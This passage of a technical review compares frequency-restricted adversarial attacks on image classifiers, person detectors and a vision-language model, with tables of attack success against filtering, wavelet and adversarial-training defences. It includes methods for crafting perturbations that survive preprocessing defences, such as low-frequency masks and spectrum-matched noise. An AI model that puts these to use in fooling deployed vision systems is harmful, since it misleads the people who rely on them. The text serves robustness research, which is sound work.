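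With a budget of 16 grey levels and a generator trained on ResNet-50, LFAA made DenseNet-121 output the target label for 80.1% of images. C-GSP, an earlier method with the same generator architecture, reached 55.2%. LFAA also did better on average against seven defences, at 36.8% compared with 29.4%. It beat C-GSP on one of the two adversarially trained models among them and lost on the other.

### What a filter leaves behind

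The main objection to filtering is that a smooth perturbation passes through unchanged, as the flat shift did in the four-pixel example. The filter restricts the attacker to smooth perturbations, so it helps only to the extent that smooth attacks are harder to find.

Guo and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner results suggest that, for an ordinary ResNet-50, adversarial perturbations are not much harder to find when they are restricted to low frequencies, unless the allowed band is very narrow. A model trained on filtered images might respond differently.

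Fine detail may not even cause most of the accuracy loss in unrestricted attacks. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) removed parts of PGD perturbations while leaving the photographs untouched, which no real defender could do. They used a wavelet transform to split each perturbation into one coarse band and three fine ones, all with the same number of coefficients. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-152, with perturbation budgets in grey levels. Without an attack, the model's accuracy is about 79%.

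| Part of the perturbation removed | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse band | 18% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Either fine band other than the diagonal one | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine diagonal band | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything except the fine diagonal band | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Removing the coarse band helped more than removing any one fine band, though accuracy remained very low. The fine diagonal band did little harm by itself. Niu and colleagues found that removing all three fine bands together was not enough either, so they recommend defending every band. Their coarse band includes waves as short as about four pixels, so the result is weak evidence about very smooth perturbations.

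Some newer defences depend even more on the low frequencies being clean. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then reconstructs the image with a generative model. To preserve the original photograph, Pei and colleagues copy the low-frequency amplitudes of the attacked image into the reconstruction at every step. If an attacker had altered those amplitudes, the purifier would restore the alteration. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025), however, reports that another purifier, GridPure, changes low frequencies significantly, while resizing mainly changes high ones.

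### Patches, textures and several bands at once

Printed patches and patterned clothes can also get past a high-frequency filter, because they contain large blocks of colour. They are visible, and their pixel changes are not limited to small values, but they cover only part of the image. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested defences for person detectors in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Adding a JPEG-based filter to an adversarially trained detector lowered its average precision under a patch attack from 55.5% to 52.6%.

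Their own method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), uses wavelets to measure detail at three scales. It blurs any region where the detail is unusually strong at one of those scales, then runs the detector. ASD repeats this with different numbers of scales and merges the detections. With an adversarially trained detector, the full method kept 88.0% average precision under the patch attack, compared with 75.7% when it used only the finest scale.

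Zhang, Chang and colleagues also designed three patch attacks that assume the attacker knows the defence. One follows gradients through ASD, another adds a penalty for wavelet detail, and the third limits the patch to a narrow range of brightness so that its detail stays below the threshold.

| Defence | Gradients through ASD | Penalty on detail | Narrow brightness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD alone | 71.7% | 71.9% | 58.8% |
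| ASD with adversarial training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 92.7% |

Adversarial clothing was harder to defend against. Under adaptive attacks with two kinds of clothing texture, the combined defence scored 70.1% and 54.6%, compared with 29.1% and 39.6% for adversarial training alone.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues also tested NumbOD. The undefended detector kept 12.3% average precision, ASD raised that to 18.5%, and adversarial training alone raised it to 93.3%. Adding ASD to adversarial training made almost no difference (93.2%). Zhou and colleagues had found that NumbOD remained effective after adversarial training, but they fine-tuned existing detectors, while Zhang, Chang and colleagues used a detector from earlier work devoted to adversarial training. The quality of the training probably explains much of the disagreement.

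Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that adversarial training covers whatever ASD misses, because a pattern with weak wavelet detail must be a small change in pixel values. But they prove only the converse, that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the detail at scale i is at most 2ⁱε. Evenly brightening a large area by any amount creates no wavelet detail except at the edges. The penalty on detail pushes a patch towards such smooth patterns. It had little success against the combined defence, but it only discourages fine detail, whereas a frequency mask would rule it out.

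## The case that no frequency band is special

Proponents of the third view accept that smooth perturbations and fine static can both fool a network. They think a network has weaknesses at every frequency, and that its training images, design and training method determine which ones an attack finds.

### One gradient map

After examining the gradient for a single image, chosen at random from CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues conjectured that every frequency band is vulnerable. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's DCT coefficients at the attack's first step and plotted it as a heat map. Many of the strong entries were at low frequencies, and some were at high ones. Wang and colleagues warned that removing or blurring some frequencies may only patch known weaknesses.

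One image can refute the claim that adversarial perturbations must be high-frequency, but it can't show what is typical. The gradient measures only how steep the loss is at the starting point, not whether an attack confined to low or high frequencies would succeed. The model was probably the adversarially trained network that Wang and colleagues attacked elsewhere in the paper. Perturbations against such networks tend to be smoother, so a network without adversarial training might have produced a different map.

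### Testing one frequency at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, had already made a more systematic map. For each frequency (i, j), they took a single wave U with a Euclidean length of 1 and added it to the test images:

$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here v sets the size of the change and r is randomly +1 or −1. The model's error rate on the altered images is plotted as one square of a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. The method only requires testing the model separately at each frequency, without computing gradients.

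The CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 images and perturbations of length 4, which means a typical change of at least 18 grey levels per pixel value. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies, and an ordinary ImageNet network gave a similar result.

These waves are much larger than a usual adversarial perturbation, and nobody optimised them to fool the network, so the map measures average sensitivity rather than the worst case. Yin and colleagues argued that if a network fails on such waves at nearly every frequency, an attacker who searches the low frequencies should find errors easily. They therefore did not expect JPEG compression, or any other way of removing fine detail, to stop a determined attacker. The exception at the very lowest frequencies suggests that the smoothest patterns would work poorly as attacks on an ordinary network.

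### How training moves the weak bands

Yin and colleagues made the same map for two other networks, one trained on images with random noise and one trained adversarially. Both were much more robust than the ordinary network at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When the added noise contained only a few of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

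The same trade-off appeared with more familiar kinds of image damage. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for each kind, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise (fine grain) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
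| Altered contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17 points on foggy images, compared with 9 points on undamaged ones. The contrast result is weaker evidence because accuracy fell by only 5 points, less than on undamaged images.

Yin and colleagues then ran PGD on each network and measured the frequencies of the successful perturbations. The energy was spread evenly across the spectrum for the ordinary network but concentrated at low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, much as in a photograph. They cautioned that such statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation.

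Later work on CIFAR-10 supports this. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) describes swapping frequency components between clean images and their attacked versions. The middle and high frequencies of the attacked images caused most of the damage to ordinary models, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it to adversarially trained models. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also covers work in which adversarial training made models more resistant to high-frequency perturbations but more vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

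The shift does not occur on every dataset, however. Maiya and colleagues confined attacks to single frequencies and found that adversarial training reversed the pattern of weak and strong frequencies on CIFAR-10. On two datasets of larger images, it did not reverse the pattern but improved robustness across the spectrum. They concluded that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset.

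They also adversarially trained 64 models per dataset, each on perturbations of a single frequency, and attacked every model at every frequency. Each model resisted attacks at its own training frequency. Models trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained on low frequencies resisted a narrower range. So even if every band contains weaknesses, it still matters which band a defender trains on.

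Maiya and colleagues present their low-frequency results as contradicting those of Yin and colleagues, but the two seem compatible. In both papers, training on low-frequency perturbations made networks more robust to such perturbations. Yin and colleagues also found that matching the frequencies of fog was not enough to prepare a network for fog. When they trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, it became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

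### Networks trained on a single band

If useful information exists at every frequency, a network should be able to learn from any band. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested this in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They filtered ImageNet down to each of eight narrow bands and trained a small convolutional network from scratch on each one. They also aimed a version of PGD at each band in turn to attack a standard network that classifies about 73% of ordinary images correctly. The table shows five of the bands, numbered by distance from the lowest frequency, and the approximate share of all coefficients in each.

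| Band | Share of coefficients | Accuracy of a network trained on this band | Accuracy of the standard network under attack in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 1.4% | 58.6% | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 4.2% | 59.3% | 4.8% |
| 45–60 | 9.9% | 59.5% | 5.1% |
| 75–90 | 15.5% | 57.6% | 3.0% |
| 105–120 | 17.4% | 52.8% | 6.8% |

The third column is strong evidence that labels correlate with image content at every frequency. People can hardly recognise anything in most of these filtered images, yet the networks trained on them got more than half of the labels right.

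The attack results also support the third view, since attacking any one band was enough to fool the standard network on most images. Although the lowest band looks the weakest, it is probably the most effective for its size, since it has about a third as many coefficients as the next band and a twelfth as many as the highest one shown. Like DCT-PGD, this attack takes the sign of the filtered gradient, so the bands are not cleanly separated.

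To keep the perturbation inside its band, Zhang, Luo and colleagues designed a second attack, F-PGD-L, which drops both the sign and the clipping:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\frac{N}{\|g\|_1}\,g$$

Here g is the filtered gradient, N is its number of entries and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Each step therefore changes the pixels by α on average, but nothing limits how much any single pixel can change. According to the paper, the resulting perturbation is more visible than that of ordinary PGD when the band is low.

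Using this attack, they tested how well networks could classify the attacked images from the low frequencies alone, then added the higher frequencies back. For images with distinctive low-frequency content, the networks were right at first and made mistakes only as the finer detail returned. Attacks on low frequencies disturbed the features in every band, whereas attacks on high frequencies hardly affected the low-frequency features. The paper attributes the mistakes to networks tending to follow fine features when coarse and fine features point to different labels. The bands are therefore not simply equally vulnerable, because low-frequency features survive many attacks even though the final classification is still wrong.

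Training a network only on filtered images also did not make it safer in the experiment. The network trained on the lowest band kept 0.3% accuracy under attack in that band, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Attacks outside the band reduced the low-band network's accuracy to zero, although a filter in front of it could have removed most of those perturbations.

### Where wavelets locate the perturbation

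Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* that the important perturbations lie between the usual categories. They used a wavelet packet transform, which splits an image into a coarse part and a fine part, then keeps splitting each part the same way. Three rounds give eight bands. They applied the transform to clean images and to the same images after FGSM or PGD attacks, using three datasets and four network designs.

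Zhang, Zeng and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked coefficients in each band, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. The coarsest band averaged 0.9996 and the finest averaged 0.77. The lowest averages, 0.65 and 0.69, were in two intermediate bands that the paper describes as the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands. They concluded that perturbations are concentrated in those two bands.

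But cosine similarity measures how large the perturbation is relative to the photograph's own content in a band, not how much of the perturbation the band contains, and photographs have very little content in most fine bands. If the perturbation is unrelated to the photograph, a similarity of 0.65 means it is about 1.2 times as strong as the photograph in that band, while 0.9996 means it is about 3% as strong. If the photograph were 40 times as strong in the coarsest band as in the fine one, a perturbation equally strong in both would produce these two figures. The measurements are therefore compatible with a perturbation spread evenly over the spectrum.

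The paper's own attack experiment also suggests that these similarities are a poor guide to vulnerability. The attack queries the model, changing wavelet coefficients at random and keeping the changes that lower its confidence in the correct label. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of images when confined to the coarsest band, where the similarity was highest. The success rates for the two intermediate bands, each attacked alone, were 63.7% and 82.2%. Attacking all three bands together succeeded on 99.5% of images, but it took more queries (235 on average, versus 182 for the coarsest band alone) and larger perturbations.

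### A test on a vision-language model

The most direct recent comparison comes from Wani and colleagues, who in February 2026 attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small language model that accepts images, using 400 multiple-choice questions about pictures from the SEED-Bench benchmark. They compared unrestricted PGD with one version confined to low frequencies and another confined to high frequencies, all with a budget of 8/255.

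| Attack | Attack success rate | Prediction-flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted PGD | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low-frequency PGD | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High-frequency PGD | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The high-frequency attack succeeded on 13 more questions out of 400 than the low-frequency attack, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The low-frequency attack led by three questions on prediction-flip rate, which counts every change of answer, even from one wrong answer to another. Wani and colleagues concluded that the model's decisions depend on low and high frequencies together.

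The high-frequency attack also did slightly better than the unrestricted one, which could have used the same perturbations. So the unrestricted search missed the best attack on some images, and small differences between the three versions may come from the search rather than the model.

A second experiment makes these results harder to interpret. Wani and colleagues replaced the optimised perturbation with random noise at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255. About half of the answers changed, whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or unfiltered. By comparison, rotating the picture changed only 12.2% of the same model's answers in the paper's main experiments. If weak random noise really changes half of the answers, much of PGD's 95% flip rate needs no optimisation, and similar rates across bands are weaker evidence about adversarial weaknesses. The paper's formula also does not rescale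 the noise after filtering, so the bands may not have received equal energy.

### A budget built from overlapping waves

Kouni and colleagues avoid choosing between low and high frequencies. The budget in their September 2026 attack is a weighted length computed with the overlapping waves of a Gabor frame. These waves have a position as well as a frequency, so they can describe an edge or a patch of texture in one place, whereas a DCT wave extends across the whole image.

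They tested how well the attack transfers between models, including defended models from RobustBench. Most of the defended models were adversarially trained, some with other defences as well. The table gives the average success rate over pairs of different defended models. F-PGD is the signed attack by Zhang, Luo and colleagues.

| Dataset and budget | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | F-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
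| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 83.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

On ordinary ImageNet models at 4/255, the Gabor attack reached 74.5%, compared with about 33% for the other two. Kouni and colleagues attribute its lead to the frame's structure, which they believe matches sensitivities shared by different networks.

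But the budgets in each row are equal only in the volume of perturbations they allow. AutoAttack and F-PGD obeyed the usual ℓ∞ bound, while the Gabor attack had a different limit, chosen to match that volume. The Gabor limit allows long perturbations in some directions and only short ones in others. In a direction with a hundredth of the typical weight, a perturbation can be ten times as long, and individual pixels are limited only by the valid range of brightness. Some of the Gabor attack's advantage may therefore come from larger pixel changes. Kouni and colleagues compared visual quality on example images, and their attack scored slightly better, but that does not show how the attacks would compare under a shared pixel limit.

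The experiment also did not compare frequency bands. It shows that an attack can transfer well without favouring a band chosen in advance, which fits the third view but doesn't test it.

### What a generous budget can hide

The main objection to the third view is that similar success rates do not imply similar vulnerability. Suppose a model fails under high-frequency perturbations of two grey levels, but low-frequency perturbations must reach five levels to have the same effect. With a budget of eight levels, both attacks succeed almost every time and the bands look equally vulnerable, but with a budget of three, only the high-frequency attack works.

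When Guo and colleagues confined the Carlini-Wagner attack to the lowest eighth of the frequencies, its success rate stayed at 100%, but the mean squared change to the image was 2.5 times as large.

The vision-language test is open to this objection because Wani and colleagues report PGD results at only one budget. The Gabor results may have a similar problem. Doubling the budget barely changed the attack's success on defended ImageNet models and slightly lowered it on CIFAR-100, so the smaller budget probably already exceeded what the attack needed. A better test would compare the bands at several budgets, or measure the smallest perturbation in each band that changes the model's answer.

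The objection does not affect the weaker claim that every broad frequency band contains perturbations that fool the model. However, attack success rates near 100% cannot show whether some bands need much smaller perturbations than others.

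## What decides whether low frequencies help

In 2019, Sharma and colleagues ran the experiment that most directly separates the three views. They attacked the same models under the same pixel budgets and changed only the frequencies the perturbation could use. Low-frequency attacks outperformed attacks limited to any other band, but they beat an unrestricted attack only when a defended model was involved.

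### Smaller search or lower frequencies

A low-frequency mask removes fine detail from the perturbation, and it also leaves the attack with fewer values to choose. To tell these effects apart, Sharma and colleagues built four kinds of mask that each keep n² coefficients. At n = 128, on images 299 pixels square, each mask keeps 18.3% of them:

| Mask | Coefficients kept | Length of the waves |
|---|---|---|
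| Low | The 128 lowest frequencies in each direction | At least 4.7 pixels along a row or column |
| Middle | A band with equal numbers of coefficients below and above it | 2.6 to 3.1 pixels in the finer direction |
| High | The outermost band | 2.0 to 2.2 pixels in the finer direction |
| Random | About 29 rows and 29 columns of the coefficient table | All lengths |

They repeated the test with n = 256, 64 and 32, and averaged the results over three draws of the random mask. The attack used repeated sign steps with momentum, the method that had won the attack side of the 2017 NeurIPS competition. They ran it on 1,000 images from the competition's development kit, with one or ten steps at 16/255 for untargeted attacks and ten steps at 32/255 for targeted ones.

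The low mask produced a higher success rate than the other three throughout. All four masks let the attack choose the same number of values, so a smaller search space can't explain the difference. The random mask did worse even though it keeps about 18% of the low-frequency coefficients. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same trends as the low mask.

"Middle" is a little misleading, because a band in the middle of the coefficient count is still very fine. Half of all the coefficients belong to patterns with a wavelength shorter than about 2.8 pixels in at least one direction, and the middle mask narrows around that length as n shrinks. Sharma and colleagues therefore showed that smooth waves work better than waves about three pixels long. They did not test wavelengths of, say, 10 to 20 pixels separately, and every low mask with n = 64 or above includes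 them. The masks with n = 256 are also a weak test, because the low and high versions share nearly two thirds of their coefficients.

### Clean and defended targets

The clean target was NASNet-Large, then one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. The main defended target was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, which all four of the competition's top defences included in their groups of classifiers. Each of those defences also put a preprocessor in front:

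- **D1**, the winner, used a denoiser, trained so that the classifier would respond to the cleaned image as it does to the original.
- **D2** resized the image and padded its edges at random.
- **D3** sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated the image.
- **D4** applied median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

Sharma and colleagues put each preprocessor in front of the single adversarially trained model, so they tested the preprocessors, not the complete competition entries. The table compares the low mask with no mask.

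| Setting | Untargeted, 1 step | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, clean model | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| White-box, adversarially trained model | Mask better | About equal | Mask better |
| Same model with an added preprocessor | Mask much better | Mask much better | Mask much better |
| Transfer to defended models | Mask better | Mask better | Both fail |

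On the clean model, the mask made the attack worse overall, as we would expect, since restricting the perturbation can't raise the highest reachable loss. The mask helped on the defended model because the defence made the unrestricted attack much weaker, while the masked attack did about equally well on both models.

Sharma and colleagues measured a defence's protection as the relative change in an attack's success rate from the clean model to the defended one. An attack that fooled the clean model on 80% of images and the defended model on 60% would score −25%. Scores were consistently closer to zero with the low mask than without it, and almost exactly zero when the perturbations came from adversarially trained models. The researchers concluded that the defences mostly protect against fine perturbations and leave models about as vulnerable to smooth ones as before.

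That conclusion depends partly on the choice of models. NASNet and Inception-ResNet have different designs, and the adversarially trained source models all belong to the Inception family. A perturbation from an Inception network might transfer better to Inception-ResNet than to NASNet for reasons unrelated to frequency, which would hide some of the defence's benefit. This would affect masked and unmasked attacks alike, so it doesn't explain why the mask helped, but it makes "no protection at all" less certain than "much less protection".

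The preprocessor results are easier to interpret. With the low mask, the attack succeeded as often with the winning denoiser as without it, even when it had to produce one particular label out of 1,000. Most preprocessors remove fine detail or shift it out of alignment, and smooth patterns survive both. JPEG compression, which none of the four used, preserves at least 95% of the low-frequency energy at quality 50 but only 56.5% of the high-frequency energy, according to *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026). However, Sharma and colleagues computed the perturbation without the preprocessor. If they had followed gradients through it, the mask might have added little.

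Sharma and colleagues suggested two explanations for why adversarial training fails to protect models against smooth perturbations, but did not choose between them. Smooth changes might be inherently harder to resist because they overlap with the content that identifies an object. Or the attack used in training might rarely produce smooth perturbations, so the model never learns to resist them. The band-by-band training by Maiya and colleagues favours the second explanation, because each of their models, including those trained on low frequencies, became more resistant in the band it was trained on.

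### Steps, transfer and targets

The number of steps matters because a mask mainly makes the search easier. With one step, the low-frequency mask improved the untargeted white-box attack on the adversarially trained model. With ten steps, the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently, so the mask no longer gave an advantage. The targeted attack was still hard after ten steps, and the mask still helped it. A few hundred steps might have removed that gain too, but Sharma and colleagues stopped at ten.

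This "defended" model therefore had very little white-box robustness at 16/255. Current tests use a much smaller budget. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) trains and tests ImageNet models at 4/255, following RobustBench's standard. A low-frequency mask could have a different effect at that budget, against a model that an unrestricted attack doesn't already defeat.

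Sharma and colleagues tested transfer by computing perturbations on four sources: one clean model, a group of three clean models, one adversarially trained model and a group of three adversarially trained models. They applied the perturbations from each source to the five defended targets, for 20 pairs in total. The low-frequency mask clearly raised the average untargeted success rate, but it did not improve transfer between clean models. Their explanation is that clean models share weaknesses at many frequencies, so a mask removes perturbations that would have transferred, while defended models share fewer weaknesses outside the low band.

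If networks trained on similar photographs shared a special sensitivity to smooth patterns, as predicted, the mask should have improved transfer between clean models too, but it did not.

Targeted transfer failed with and without the mask. A targeted perturbation has to push the image towards a single label, and a direction that does so on one network may lead to a different label on another. Removing fine detail doesn't fix this. Later attacks have made progress by other means. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, for instance, relies only partly on filtering. The 2019 failure was probably due more to the attack methods of the time than to frequency.

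### Why CIFAR-10 showed no gain

Sharma and colleagues repeated the low-frequency test on CIFAR-10. They attacked the adversarially trained model from Mądry's group with the attack used in its training, ten steps at 8/255. The table gives success rates, and n = 32 means no mask.

| Cutoff n | Coefficients kept | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained model | Transfer from a clean model |
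|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Every reduction in n weakened both the white-box attack and transfer from an adversarially trained model. The last column is flat because perturbations from the clean model hardly did anything at any cutoff. The target model already misclassifies 12.9% of ordinary images, and the success rates seem to include those errors.

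The attack with n = 4 used only 16 of the 1,024 coefficients per colour channel, but once the 12.9% is subtracted, it still caused about a third as many extra errors as the unrestricted attack. This fits the claim that smooth directions hold a disproportionately large share of the gradient, even though the mask lowered the success rate.

Sharma and colleagues think CIFAR-10 images are too small to have a varied spectrum. The finest pattern in a CIFAR-10 image has about 16 full waves from one side to the other, as does the finest pattern that the smallest ImageNet mask allows. On this view, everything in a CIFAR-10 image is already low-frequency.

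The experiments differed in training as well as image size. The CIFAR-10 model was trained against a multi-step attack, and such attacks produce smoother perturbations as the model becomes robust. This may have exposed it to low-frequency perturbations in a way that the ImageNet model's training didn't. The white-box results also differ less than they seem to, since the mask gave no gain on ImageNet either with ten untargeted steps. The main difference is in transfer to a defended model, which the mask improved on ImageNet and weakened on CIFAR-10.

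A later result makes the size explanation less convincing. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved the damaging part of the perturbation towards low and middle frequencies, so even a 32-pixel image has enough of a spectrum for training to change which bands matter. Settling the question would require training ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models the same way and running the four masks on both. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also finds that the perturbation's spectrum depends on both the dataset and the model's frequency preference, which is a good reason to avoid changing both at once.

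### Are equal pixel budgets fair?

All of these comparisons give each band the same ℓ∞ budget. If the budget is meant to keep perturbations too small to notice, this favors smooth ones. From example images at 16/255, Sharma and colleagues judged the low-frequency perturbations visible at n = 128 and below, while unrestricted ones remained imperceptible even at 32/255. The smooth perturbations added blotches but didn't change what the picture showed.

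An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, but people don't see each pixel separately. Suppose a viewer stands far enough back that each block of 8 × 8 pixels blends into a single spot. If a perturbation raises or lowers each pixel independently by 16 levels, the 64 changes mostly cancel, and the spot changes by about 2 levels. If the perturbation brightens the whole block by 16 levels, the spot changes by 16, although the ℓ∞ budget is the same. Blurring an image before classification averages pixels in much the same way, so the perturbations that survive this preprocessing tend to be the ones people can see.

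Zhang, Chang and colleagues proved a limit on wavelet detail that shows the same imbalance. At ε = 16, it permits 32 levels at the finest scale and 128 at the third, so a single limit on pixel changes leaves much more room for coarse patterns.

One remedy is to set a separate budget for each frequency band. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does this with just-noticeable differences, estimates of the smallest change people can detect at each frequency. The attack uses a single perturbation for many images. It generally caused errors on more images when it could use more bands, and on the most when it could use the full spectrum. Low-frequency perturbations showed up mainly as patches of odd colour, while middle- and high-frequency ones looked like faint texture.

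Another approach divides an attack's success rate by how different the image looks. A master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, perturbs the coefficients of JPEG files directly and finds that middle frequencies often give the most success for the perceived change, especially when the defender uses JPEG compression. The best band can therefore depend on how the change is measured. Low frequencies seem to work best against a defended model when the change is measured in pixel values, but middle frequencies may work better when it is measured by visibility.

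Attacks with the same nominal budget can differ widely in how visible they are, and frequency isn't the only reason. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16 grey levels, and chose the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to choose exactly half, so the percentages rank the attacks against each other and don't measure how often people would notice them in normal use.

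How much the visibility of smooth perturbations matters depends on the purpose of the test. If nobody looks at the images before a machine acts on them, a visible blotch doesn't prevent the attack, and the model's changed answer is still wrong. If the aim is robustness to changes people can't see, smooth perturbations need a smaller budget, and Sharma and colleagues didn't measure how well their attack works at one. They suggested that a model might achieve such robustness without adversarial training by relying on low frequencies. But when Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained a network on only the lowest band, attacks within that band succeeded almost every time, so the idea would work only if the budget for smooth changes were much tighter.

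### Matching the photograph's own spectrum

In December 2025, Yoshida and Okuda at Doshisha University in Japan introduced a different way to make perturbations less conspicuous, an attack called Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP). According to the university's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, takes its DCT, and shapes the coefficients to follow an envelope derived from the photograph's spectrum. Unlike a fixed mask, which treats a clear sky and a gravel path alike, this envelope should allow very little fine detail in the sky and a good deal in the gravel, where the stones help to hide it.

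Yoshida and Okuda introduced Frequency Cosine Similarity to measure the match between the shape of the perturbation's spectrum and that of the image. Because IFAP is built to make those shapes agree, a high score is weak evidence by itself. But they also report that IFAP preserves the original's structure and texture better than existing attacks on images of house numbers, everyday objects, terrain and fabrics. The attack fooled a range of network designs and was more robust than other attacks to JPEG compression and blurring.

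We would expect this resistance to those two filters because the perturbation has the same mostly low-frequency profile as the photograph. Filters designed to preserve the photograph will largely preserve the perturbation too. This is a problem for defences that look for unusual fine detail. *MANI-Pure*, for example, mainly purifies high frequencies, so an attack like IFAP would be a good test of it.

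IFAP's envelope keeps every band in which the photograph has content, so IFAP doesn't show that low frequencies are the strongest. It does suggest that an attacker can make perturbations that survive preprocessing, one benefit of a low-frequency mask, without the obvious blotches.

### Can one defence cover several bands?

Training a model against both fine and low-frequency perturbations is difficult, though it is the obvious remedy if defended models are weak at low frequencies because they trained on fine perturbations. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) studies joint training against ordinary pixel attacks, whose energy is mostly at higher frequencies, and colour attacks, which are mostly low-frequency because they shift the colours of the whole image.

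They give a geometric reason for the conflict. To tell two classes apart, a model has to respond to some direction u in pixel space, so the gradient g must satisfy g · u ≥ C for some margin C. Under Euclidean length, the shortest gradient that does this has length C/‖u‖. Now suppose the model must also ignore every change within a set of directions V, such as shifts of colour. The gradient may no longer have any component in V, and its minimum length becomes

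$$\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u, V)}$$

where dist(u, V) is the length of the part of u that lies outside V. If u makes an angle of 30 degrees with V, that part is half as long as u, and the shortest possible gradient doubles. A longer gradient means that small pixel changes move the loss further. Resistance to one kind of attack therefore costs resistance to the other, at least to a first approximation. The argument works for any subspace, so V could equally be the low-frequency coefficients of Sharma and colleagues: a model that ignored every smooth change would have to lean harder on whatever was left.

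Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling (TaFD) uses separate weights for different groups of attacks. During training, it sorts the known attacks into six clusters by their spectra, and a small classifier learns to recognise which cluster an image belongs to. At several points in the main network, a layer transforms the features to the frequency domain, applies a smooth mask for that cluster, and passes the result through weights reserved for the cluster.

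Two of the seven test attacks were pixel attacks, with ℓ∞ and Euclidean budgets, and the other five altered colour or lightness. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. Mean-AT averages the losses from all the attacks during training, and RAMP is a method for resisting pixel attacks with several kinds of budget.

| Attack | TaFD | Mean-AT | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 73.5% | 51.3% |
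| Pixel attack, ℓ∞ (8/255) | 13.6% | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Pixel attack, Euclidean (0.5) | 33.8% | 24.3% | 36.7% |
| ACE (colour filter) | 37.4% | 30.3% | 2.9% |
| ALA (lightness) | 51.2% | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| HSVAdv (hue and saturation) | 33.4% | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| ReColorAdv (colour mapping) | 19.8% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| RetouchUAA (photo retouching) | 34.2% | 29.8% | 1.8% |
| Average of the seven | 31.9% | 25.6% | 13.3% |

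TaFD has the best average, but its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is only about half of RAMP's. RAMP's 25.5% matches training on that attack alone, so covering the other attacks still lowers TaFD's accuracy on this one. TaFD also led on CIFAR-10, averaging 60.2% compared with 54.7% for Mean-AT. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images Xie and colleagues shrank to 32 pixels, it led with one network design, but with the other its 12.2% was below Mean-AT (13.5%) and MNG (14.1%). In a second set of tests, which added an attack that bends the image and one that stays close to realistic images, TaFD had the best average in all six combinations of dataset and network.

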